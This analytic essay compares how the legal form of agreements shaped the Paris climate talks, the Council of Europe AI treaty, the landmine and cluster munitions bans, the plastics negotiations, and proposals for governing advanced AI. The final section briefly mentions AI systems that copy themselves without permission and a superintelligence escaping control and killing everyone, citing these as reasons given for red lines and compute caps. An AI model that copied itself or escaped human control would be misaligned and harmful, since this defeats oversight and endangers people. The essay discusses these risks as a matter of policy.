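The last issue in Paris was whether developed countries "shall" or "should" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for absolute emission cuts. The final draft used "shall" for developed countries and only encouraged developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Bodansky describes "shall" as an error that had turned an intended recommendation into an obligation. American officials noticed the word on the last day, and the conference restored "should" as a correction to the text just before adopting the agreement.

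The word "shall" could have kept the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Under American law, a president can join some international agreements without Senate approval, and presidents have done so since George Washington. This depends partly on what the agreement requires. President Obama's lawyers needed obligations that were procedural, that repeated duties the Senate had approved in the 1992 convention, or that matched existing American law. A new duty to adopt an economy-wide target arguably met none of these conditions, and the Senate was very unlikely to approve the agreement. For the same reason, Secretary of State John Kerry had insisted before the conference that the outcome would not be a treaty, by which he meant a treaty in the American sense, one that goes to the Senate.

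The dispute over "shall" and "should" comes closer to a pure dispute about form than any other in space, cyber security, biological weapons or climate. The United States rejected a sentence with "shall" and accepted the same sentence with "should". It had already pledged an economy-wide target, so it did not object to the substance of the sentence. The dispute over "implement" is harder to classify. China and India have no equivalent of the US Senate's two-thirds rule, so their resistance to binding targets must have had other causes.

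### How much the legal form matters

Bodansky considers legal form important but would not judge the Paris Agreement by it alone. A treaty usually needs the legislature's approval, so it signals wider domestic support than a declaration does. Officials may feel more obliged to comply with law, other governments may judge a breach more harshly, and campaigners can use a legal duty to press their own government. Some negotiators also wanted binding language because the public tends to regard it as a sign of success. But studies of compliance have not settled how large these effects are, and binding targets may lead some governments to promise less or not join.

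In June 2015, as Evans reported, Bodansky described this as a trade-off between ambition, participation and compliance. In an example with invented numbers, one agreement has binding targets and covers a quarter of the world's emissions, as Kyoto did. Its members promise cuts of 20 percent and deliver nine tenths of them, so global emissions fall by 4.5 percent. Another has voluntary targets and covers 95 percent of emissions, but its members promise cuts of only 10 percent. It cuts global emissions by more than the binding agreement only if its members deliver more than about 47 percent of what they promised.

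The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, gives legal form more weight. WRI's *Form AND Function* presents a binding agreement as the highest expression of political will, which signals to companies and investors that governments will enforce their climate policies. It compares such agreements to credit ratings, an argument about reputation much like Lipson's. WRI also values common rules for measuring, reporting and verifying emissions, and argues that many countries have backed their targets with domestic law.

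Much of this case would still hold if Paris were a political agreement. Investors can look at domestic laws whatever the agreement's legal form, and governments can criticise one another for breaking a political promise. The non-binding Helsinki Final Act had considerable influence on human rights because of its regular review conferences. WRI's argument is stronger on reporting. A government might easily stop submitting voluntary reports when the figures are embarrassing, leaving the other parties nothing to review. Christiana Figueres, then the UN's climate chief, thought targets that countries chose themselves might be more effective than binding ones set from above.

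### An experiment on pledge and review

The Paris system depends on countries raising their pledges and keeping them because others are watching. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a simple version of it on 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 39 groups of five. Each student had five black poker chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute to the group. Each also had a €19 fund that they could lose but not contribute.

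Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip contributed, of either colour. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20, which represented catastrophic climate change. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk of this loss by two percentage points. A red chip above that level was therefore worth €2.25 to the group, but only 45 cents to the student who gave up €1 to contribute it. Each student would leave with €24 if everybody contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

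The groups began by choosing a target, and each member then pledged a number of chips, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The members contributed in two rounds and could see what the others had given. In some groups, the members also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end.

Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Groups that graded one another at the end contributed 19 percent more on average than groups without review, which reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. But a difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine if review had no effect (*P* = .112). Grading at the earlier points made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

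In the groups that graded between the rounds, students graded one another on what they had given, and their pledges made no difference to the grades. The number of free riders, who gave five chips or fewer in the first round, was a major difference between the groups that failed and those that succeeded. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 free riders each, while the eleven groups that gave at least 75 averaged 0.09. Other members gave less when they saw somebody holding back.

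Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, but recommended combining it with other agreements, such as a limit under the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Governments adopted such a limit in Kigali in October 2016. In a later experiment, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues also found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, although it could act as a safeguard (*Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, 2021).

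The Magdeburg experiment did not test binding pledges, so it cannot show that they would have worked better. The students also had an easier task than governments. They could see exactly what everyone had given, and their pledges were all in the same unit, whereas nearly two hundred countries express their targets in different ways.

### What the countries have pledged and done

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges every year with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. Its October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. If countries kept all their new pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a 24 percent cut, and returning to 1.5°C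 by 2100, after the smallest overshoot still possible, would require 45 percent.

If countries fully met their pledges, the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A binding duty to meet the existing targets could therefore prevent roughly 0.2°C of warming, if every country complied. The larger shortfall is in the targets themselves. Making them binding would reduce that shortfall only if governments then promised more, and the United States argued in Paris that they would promise less.

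The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) gives another reason not to rely on good compliance figures. He writes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were already on course to produce. Downs and colleagues would expect this of governments that choose their own commitments.

Some countries have not met even the binding requirement to submit new plans. These were due in February 2025, but UNEP's 2026 figures include them from only around two thirds of countries. Legal force evidently does not guarantee that a government will submit a plan on time, which is far easier than cutting emissions.

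Some results are encouraging. Emissions grew by 0.8 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year before the Paris Agreement, and solar and wind power have expanded faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But nobody knows how much of this the agreement caused, since cheaper technology would have slowed emissions growth somewhat without it.

### The 2025 court opinion and the American withdrawal

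In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges answered on 23 July 2025 with a unanimous advisory opinion, the fifth unanimous one in the Court's history according to the American Society of International Law. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, but it carries great weight with courts and lawyers.

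The International Court of Justice held that both sentences of Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement bind every country individually, a stricter reading than Bodansky's in 2016. He had argued that the second sentence created no individual duty to implement or achieve a national plan, partly because it refers to "Parties" and not "each Party". Under the Court's reading, a country must make its best efforts to meet its target, with measures reasonably capable of achieving it, but need not guarantee that it will succeed. The country in the earlier example, which promised a cut of 40 percent and managed 25, would not be in breach merely because it fell short, but it could be if it had passed no serious climate laws.

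The Court also limited governments' freedom to choose their targets. Article 4.3 provides that each new plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The Court treated this as a requirement, although some governments had argued that it was only an exhortation, and under Bodansky's general guide to treaty verbs "will" does not create a duty. The judges concluded that countries must do their utmost, and that their plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A court with jurisdiction could order a country with an inadequate plan to adopt a better one.

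The opinion could strengthen the agreement without new negotiations, but it could also make the next negotiations harder, since governments that accepted mild wording in 2015 now know that judges may read it strictly. But the Court did not turn the "should" in Article 4.4 into a duty, so the correction the United States obtained on the last day still stands.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement allows a party to withdraw on a year's notice, so neither withdrawal was a breach. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the latest withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its projections. Senate approval of the agreement might have made leaving politically harder, but would not have prevented it. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile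 Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved that treaty thirty years earlier.

Withdrawing from the climate treaties does not end a country's climate obligations, according to the International Court of Justice. Customary international law, which arises from general state practice and needs no signature, gives all states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies meet that duty. Other governments would struggle to bring a case over this duty to the Court against the United States, which ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986.

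## Settling legal form first: the European AI treaty, landmines and plastics

The climate negotiators settled legal force late, and made some provisions binding and others not. In other negotiations, governments agreed to write a treaty before they negotiated its contents. If disputes over legal form are a main cause of lost time, those negotiations should have gone faster than the talks on autonomous weapons, or produced stronger rules.

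### A treaty from the first meeting

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, often through treaties such as the Budapest Convention. In 2019 it asked a committee to study whether AI needed its own legal framework, and in December 2020 the committee argued for a new treaty.

Before drafting any articles, the committee had to choose between an ordinary convention and a framework convention, according to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give rights to individuals, whereas a framework convention would leave governments considerable discretion. The committee favoured a framework because it thought that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation,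 and that more states would agree to be bound if the treaty required less of them.

A second committee was set up to negotiate the text. Its terms of reference left legal form slightly open, since the result "can be composed of" a binding instrument and further binding or non-binding ones for particular sectors (Council of Europe, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, 2021). At its first meeting, on 4 to 6 April 2022, the committee unanimously recommended a binding instrument (Council of Europe, *Abridged Report*, 2022), and on 30 June the organisation's Committee of Ministers told it to write one. By then, governments in the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for eight years without settling the legal form.

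The next delay arose because the European Union was still writing its AI Act, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that might conflict with an unfinished law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which relies largely on interviews with people close to the negotiations, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave the Commission a mandate in November 2022. EU member states could not negotiate individually in the meantime, so the committee moved its November meeting to 2023, as Global Partners Digital (2022) complained. Hoxtell dates serious negotiation from the spring of 2023. The committee finished in March 2024, four months after its original deadline.

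Nobody in this episode objected to a treaty. Legal form may still have contributed indirectly, because the Commission needs formal authority to negotiate a treaty, and a declaration would have been less of a threat to the AI Act.

### Depth against breadth

Once they had settled on a treaty, governments had to decide how much it should demand. Hoxtell describes a trade-off between depth, meaning how precise and prescriptive the provisions would be, and breadth, meaning how many states the text would attract. (Downs and colleagues used "depth" for something else, the change in states' behaviour.)

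The Commission and many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, put wide participation first. A weak treaty made little difference to them at home, because the AI Act would bind them anyway and complying with it would satisfy the treaty. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also wanted flexible wording. Civil society groups pressed for stronger obligations, including independent oversight and outright bans on some uses of AI. Companies had little at stake. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but private sector attendance fell considerably after the committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023.

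Stoyanova compares that draft with the earlier ones. The first versions covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and gave people affected by an AI system specific rights, such as access to the relevant records and review by a human. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. It kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the adopted treaty replaced this with a duty on governments to seek to ensure that people are notified.

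Many of the remaining duties use the same wording. Under Article 8, for instance, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure adequate transparency and oversight. The duty is binding, but a government that thinks its existing laws are adequate can keep them as they are. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty is high on obligation and low on precision.

Stoyanova does not think abstract wording necessarily weakens the obligations, since the principles could guide courts applying human rights law to AI. The European Court of Human Rights uses other Council of Europe treaties this way. But future judges would have to choose to do the same with these principles, whereas a right to human review would have given claimants something specific to request.

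### Companies and national security

The longest arguments were about whom the treaty would cover. The Commission wanted governments to apply it to private companies by default, unless they opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf, and wanted each government to decide for itself whether to extend the treaty to other companies. American officials had little authority to promise more, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the Biden administration's executive order mostly applied to federal agencies.

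The American position largely prevailed. Under Article 3, a party must "address risks and impacts" from companies that are not acting for the state, but it chooses how. It may apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which, but can change its declaration at any time (Council of Europe, 2024). According to the official explanatory report, voluntary measures may be enough. A government can therefore meet a binding duty by encouraging its companies to follow a voluntary code. As in the Paris Agreement, the issue of legal form came up again inside the treaty, here within a single article.

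The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI. Any government could apply to join, and American officials argued that a state like China should not join without accepting limits on its security services. But EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to include it, and the United States gave way. Article 3 lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security interests, provided these respect international law, and excludes national defence altogether.

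An AI system that scores people for risk shows how uneven the coverage is:

- If a welfare office uses it to select claims for investigation, the treaty applies in full.
- If a bank uses it to refuse loans, the government must address the risks but can decide how.
- If an intelligence agency uses it to choose whom to watch, the government need not apply the treaty, though human rights law still binds it.
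- If an army uses it, the treaty doesn't apply.

Each side wanted to cover something the other wanted to leave out, and the final text is weak on both. The two sides could instead have made a trade, with the United States accepting rules on companies and the Europeans accepting rules on security. Neither delegation had the authority to agree to this, and a few more months of talks would not have changed that.

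### What civil society said was lost

On 5 March 2024, days before the last negotiating session, dozens of organisations warned that exempting companies from the treaty would give them a "blank check" (AlgorithmWatch, *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, 2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, had supported the treaty from the beginning and sat in the EU delegation, but it thought the draft could prove a "missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). It objected that the provisions were largely declarative and included no "red lines", meaning bans on uses with unacceptable risks. It also pointed out that ministers had ordered an instrument of a "transversal character", and that a text limited to public authorities would not meet that requirement.

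After the treaty's adoption, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also said that the general principles did not include protecting health and the environment, and that the treaty's imprecise wording would make it hard to enforce (EDRi, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate*, 2024).

Some objections were about procedure. Governments kept observers out of the group that drafted the text, partly because negotiating positions had leaked. The observers could still comment on drafts and speak in plenary sessions, and they won some changes. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement that governments assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, and with the condition that exempt security activities respect international law. Neither change closes the gaps they complained about most, but campaigners and lawyers can cite both.

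### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. By late 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

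This is a poor return for a text that negotiators weakened to attract members. Apart from the EU, the signatories are fifteen European states and five others: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All five took part in the negotiations. China, India and Russia did not, and no state from outside the negotiations has signed. ICT4Peace had warned of this in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, because governments prefer to join treaties they helped to write. It also expected the treaty to enter into force early in 2025, which proved far too optimistic.

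Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The United States may therefore have shaped the article on companies without being bound by it, as it influenced the Kyoto Protocol and then stayed out. But Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the same flexibility and have signed. Parties can also go further than the text requires. Norway declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

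If the treaty enters into force, its supervision will be light. Parties must report on their measures within two years and periodically after that, their conference has no fixed schedule, and any party can leave on three months' notice. The treaty still needs ratifications, but the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, called HUDERIA, is already in use. Any government may use it, whether or not it has signed the treaty, and a training course on it in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries.

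### Leaving the consensus forum: landmines and cluster munitions

The governments that banned anti-personnel landmines did not need everyone to join, and those that opposed a ban could not block it. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but still allowed armed forces to use many types. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates by inviting them to return by December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

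Austria wrote the first drafts of the landmine treaty, and delegates met in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States arrived late with several demands, including an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before some of the obligations took effect. The other delegations refused, the Americans withdrew their proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote. In December 122 states signed it. It entered into force on 1 March 1999 and permits no reservations, so its members, unlike parties to the AI treaty, cannot opt out of parts of it.

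Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded. In November 2006, states in the CCW again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Three months later, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted one in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It entered into force in August 2010.

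Exceptions made some of this speed possible. The cluster treaty does not cover certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions that can each detect a single target. It also lets members join military operations with states that still use cluster munitions, a provision that American allies urged. Even so, both treaties ban whole classes of weapons that many of their members owned.

The landmine treaty has about 160 members and the cluster munitions treaty about 110, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither.

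The treaties' effect is clearest in their members' arsenals. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in December 2023. Most countries that once made anti-personnel mines have stopped, and legal trade in them has almost ended. Downs and colleagues would ask how many of these governments had planned to keep the weapons. That is hard to answer, but few armies would destroy millions of usable munitions without a reason.

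Casualty figures are less conclusive. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaign groups, recorded fewer than 3,500 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2013, but more than 6,000 in 2024. The totals rise and fall with wars, and they include improvised mines laid by armed groups that no treaty binds. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, and the United States supplied it with them in 2023 and with anti-personnel mines in 2024. Any stigma the treaties created did not stop countries outside them from using or supplying these weapons when they saw a military need.

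Members have also begun to leave. Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster treaty, in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Under that treaty, a member that is at war when its six months' notice expires cannot leave until the war ends.

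These withdrawals fit Guzman's reasoning about emergencies. Governments followed a binding rule for years while the temptation to break it was mild, then abandoned it when they began to fear an invasion. But they gave notice openly instead of secretly laying mines, which suggests that legal force still affected their behavior. Most members have stayed. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet 2026) notes that Laos, where unexploded American submunitions from the 1960s and 1970s still kill people, hosted a meeting on the cluster ban in autumn 2026.

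The CCW's parties kept negotiating on cluster munitions after 2008, because the states with the largest stocks were still taking part. By 2011 they had a draft protocol, supported by the United States, that would have banned weapons made before 1980 and permitted newer ones under conditions. It would have been just as binding as the Oslo treaty and would have covered far more of the major powers' weapons. About fifty states, many of them members of the stronger treaty, rejected it in November 2011 because they feared it would make the weapons respectable again. The Oslo ban may therefore have prevented a weaker rule with more important members. It is uncertain whether the draft would have saved more lives, since it would also have authorised the newer weapons that its supporters intended to keep.

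### A binding mandate and no treaty: plastics

In March 2022, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, 175 countries agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution and aimed to finish by the end of 2024. India had proposed a voluntary framework, but the final resolution called for an "international legally binding instrument", which settled the legal form before negotiations began.

The resolution was much less clear about what the treaty should cover. It called for an instrument that addressed the "full life cycle of plastic", which the European Union, many African and Latin American countries and small island states took to start with production. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil and gas producers wanted the treaty to deal with waste. Plastic is made mostly from oil and gas, so a limit on production would reduce their sales, while better recycling and waste collection would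 not. Both sides could support the resolution because each could interpret "full life cycle" to fit the treaty it wanted, as the EU and India had done with "legal force" in Durban.

The resolution also allowed the instrument to contain "both binding and voluntary approaches", which reopened the question of which provisions would be binding. Some delegations wanted global bans on harmful products and chemicals, while others wanted national plans in which each government would choose its own measures, as governments do with climate targets.

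At the five-day second session of the plastics talks, in Paris in 2023, delegates also spent much of the first two days arguing about whether they could vote if consensus failed. They did not resolve this, and in practice the talks have proceeded by consensus, which allows a few producers to block a limit on production.

In late 2024, at what was supposed to be the last session, in Busan, more than 100 countries supported a global target to reduce plastic production, but the producing countries refused to discuss one. Governments met again in Geneva in August 2025 and negotiated through the final night, but they rejected two drafts from the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador. The first draft left out production limits, and many countries considered it worse than no treaty. The United States also opposed production limits, joining Russia and the Gulf oil states.

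Countries in the plastics talks split differently over finance than over production. Many developing countries wanted a new fund, paid for by richer states, to help them build waste systems and comply with the treaty. Donor governments preferred to use the existing Global Environment Facility and wanted wealthier developing countries and private companies to contribute. A country might side with the EU on production but oppose it on finance, which made it harder for either camp to put together a complete deal.

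Vayas Valdivieso resigned that autumn, and in February 2026 the governments held a one-day session in Geneva to elect a successor, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. They still have no treaty almost two years after their deadline. A large group could write its own, as happened with landmines, but a ban on using mines works for each army that adopts it, whereas a limit on making plastic may only move production to countries outside the treaty. The group would probably need trade restrictions against non-members, as in the Montreal Protocol, and some members would hesitate to impose them.

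### Did a settled form save time?

| Talks | Governments settled on a binding text | Text adopted | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1996 | September 1997, after 11 months | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | May 2008, after 15 months | August 2010 |
| AI (Council of Europe) | June 2022 | May 2024, after 23 months | Not yet |
| Plastics | March 2022 | None after more than four and a half years | None |

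Four sets of talks began without disputes over legal form, but their outcomes ranged from agreement in eleven months to no result. This suggests that other factors do more than disputes over form to hold negotiations back. The two weapons bans were negotiated quickly because their opponents could neither veto the text nor make it useless by staying out. The plastics talks have an equally firm mandate, but their opponents can in practice veto the text.

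The first premise, that disputes over legal form use up negotiating time, holds in a weaker version. The Council of Europe's committee dealt with form in one meeting and spent the next nine on other matters, which saved time compared with Geneva. How much is impossible to measure, because the drafting sessions were confidential and, as Stoyanova found, even governments' positions are not public. Most of the Council of Europe's members were also used to making treaties together and already shared a human rights court, an advantage that a UN body could not easily copy.

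The comparison is also complicated because governments tend to accept a binding mandate either when they already agree on the main rule, as the landmine group did, or when the mandate is vague enough to hide their disagreement, as in Nairobi. In the first case, the talks would probably have gone quickly anyway. In the second, agreeing on form early only postpones the dispute, which returns over the definition of a life cycle in the plastics talks or, in Strasbourg, over a clause on private companies.

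Settling form therefore removed one dispute in each case but led to other problems. The AI treaty has thin provisions, military powers stayed out of the mine and cluster bomb treaties, and the plastics talks deadlocked. Campaigners who responded to the November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons by urging governments to leave the CCW are in effect choosing a treaty without some military powers. They could probably have a binding text within two years, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to sign it.

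## Advanced AI: voluntary commitments, a framework treaty or binding limits first

The autonomous weapons talks have a mandate and an agreed set of elements, but no negotiating body has either for the most capable AI systems. These are general-purpose models that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, are developing. People who want international rules for them disagree about which kind of instrument should come first. The G7 governments began with voluntary commitments, and some international lawyers want a framework convention. Many of those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost everything, want binding limits immediately.

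### What companies promised and what they did

The G7's Hiroshima code, published on 30 October 2023, lists eleven actions. Under the code, companies should test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to copy themselves. They should also report publicly on what each model can do, protect models against theft and share information about incidents. Each company chooses its own tests, and the code sets no level of risk that would rule out a release.

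Supporters of voluntary rules argue that nobody yet knows enough to write permanent ones, because companies and researchers are still developing tests for AI systems. The argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for landmines, which have changed little since governments banned them.

For more than a year, nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire for companies, and twenty organisations had published answers by April. The OECD does not verify the answers, so they show which organisations were willing to report but little about whether those organisations complied.

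The commitments made by sixteen companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and later by four more, are easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

By spring 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve published frameworks, so eight of the twenty companies had not published one. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

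Wang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance with similar promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023. They scored sixteen companies on what each had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company that guarded its weights without publishing the details would have scored badly, so actual compliance may be higher.

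These records cover what is easy to check, such as whether a company has published a framework. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would stop developing a profitable model, because it sets the threshold for stopping and usually runs the tests. Competition makes a promise to stop harder to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

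### A framework convention first

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas argue that governments should begin with a framework convention on AI. They contrast it with the "piecemeal approach", in which states write a separate treaty for each problem and make no arrangements for further rules. A framework convention's duties would bind states even while they were vague, and permanent bodies, such as a regular conference of the parties, would negotiate the details.

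Supporters' best argument for a framework convention concerns who takes part. At a time of distrust, most new agreements are likely to be among small groups of friendly states. Members of a framework convention give up some freedom to choose new partners for each subject, and in return the others cannot shut them out of later talks. This would matter to countries with no leading AI company, which otherwise have little to offer in exchange for a seat at the talks.

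Villalobos and Maas concede that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they recommend a hybrid with general duties on most subjects and strict ones wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent. Governments wrote detailed rules on moving waste across borders but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas also want the convention to be open to every state, unlike the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which outsiders can join only with its parties' consent.

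Existing framework conventions have mixed records. The Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention after about two and a half years, but the parties to the CCW, also a framework convention, have not added a protocol since 2003. Permanent bodies give governments somewhere to negotiate, but they don't remove a veto. The hybrid also depends on finding matters on which governments already agree, and there were few of those for advanced AI when Villalobos and Maas were writing in 2024.

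Many people object that it is too early for any treaty because nobody can say what it would contain. David Manheim (2026) replies in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* that countries with a clear, shared goal can work out the rules during negotiations, citing two historical examples.

The first is the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty. In 2021 its members agreed that they urgently needed a legally binding instrument, but some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted secure supply chains or funds for health systems. Manheim judges the result a mishmash that contains no real commitments. In the plastics talks, governments also agreed on legal form while disagreeing about the purpose.

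The other historical example is nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union shared the goal but wanted a different method, and the two countries reached no agreement. Governments later dealt with the danger in parts, through separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. Manheim concludes that governments should start talks on superintelligence now, without waiting for a finished treaty design, and that work on a framework treaty should have begun years ago.

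Manheim's nuclear history is too optimistic in places. Only China and India have a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, though the article claims that nuclear powers have generally promised this. The first major treaties also came almost two decades after the Baruch Plan. Manheim admits the world was lucky that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and expects there to be much less time for AI.

The argument also depends on a shared goal, which Manheim takes to be that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. Governments probably do not share that goal. New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), finds no consensus among governments and companies about the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. According to a sceptical article in Lawfare, advocates of AI treaties also want new agreements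 to solve several problems, including inequality between countries, disrupted elections, biological weapons and human extinction. A conference on all of these could easily end as the pandemic talks did.

### Binding limits first

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI. The journalist Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit, with strong enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without permission. They did not insist on a treaty, although it is hard to see how a declaration could be strongly enforced. By early December 2026 governments had announced no such agreement.

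Others have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to write, proposes as its main rule a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. *Local detours on a narrow path* discusses a plan for national agencies and an international treaty to enforce a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned about superintelligence, published a more detailed draft in November 2025. It has four main rules, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce:

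- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.
- Developers must declare training runs above 10²² calculations and let monitors observe them.
- Owners must move any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to a registered site.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the other rules harder to verify.

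Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check what the registered sites use them for. Governments would supplement this with their own intelligence and protect whistleblowers.

Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A secret cluster of that size would need roughly two years of continuous running to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level at which developers must declare their work. The chip limit therefore protects the ban fairly well but does little to enforce the declaration rule. The ban on research is harder to enforce, because researchers can improve a training method on a few computers. Any improvement they hide would let others build a stronger model without exceeding the limits.

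The case for starting with binding limits is that a company or country that stops alone loses ground to competitors, so each will stop only if it can see the others stopping too. Limits that bind all competitors would also answer the common objection that a pause would hand the lead to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that almost nobody proposes a one-sided pause, and that the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China also signs.

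Aaron Scher, one of MIRI's drafters, argues in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that countries have a reason to comply that they lacked with nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but a superintelligence that escapes control would kill everyone, including its makers.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely a government thinks such a disaster is. Suppose it values a controllable superintelligence at 10 and a disaster at −100. Building the superintelligence is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below about 9 percent. If two governments agree about everything else, one that estimates 5 percent will want to build and one that estimates 20 percent will not. The first would have to be persuaded or paid to stop, though it might still prefer a ban on everyone to a race that somebody else could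 win.

Scher also compares AI with the Montreal Protocol. The market for the main ozone-depleting chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets annual sales against a company's total value. Scher estimates that the AI industry is roughly thirty times larger than the chemicals market was, so governments would still be giving up much more by limiting AI.

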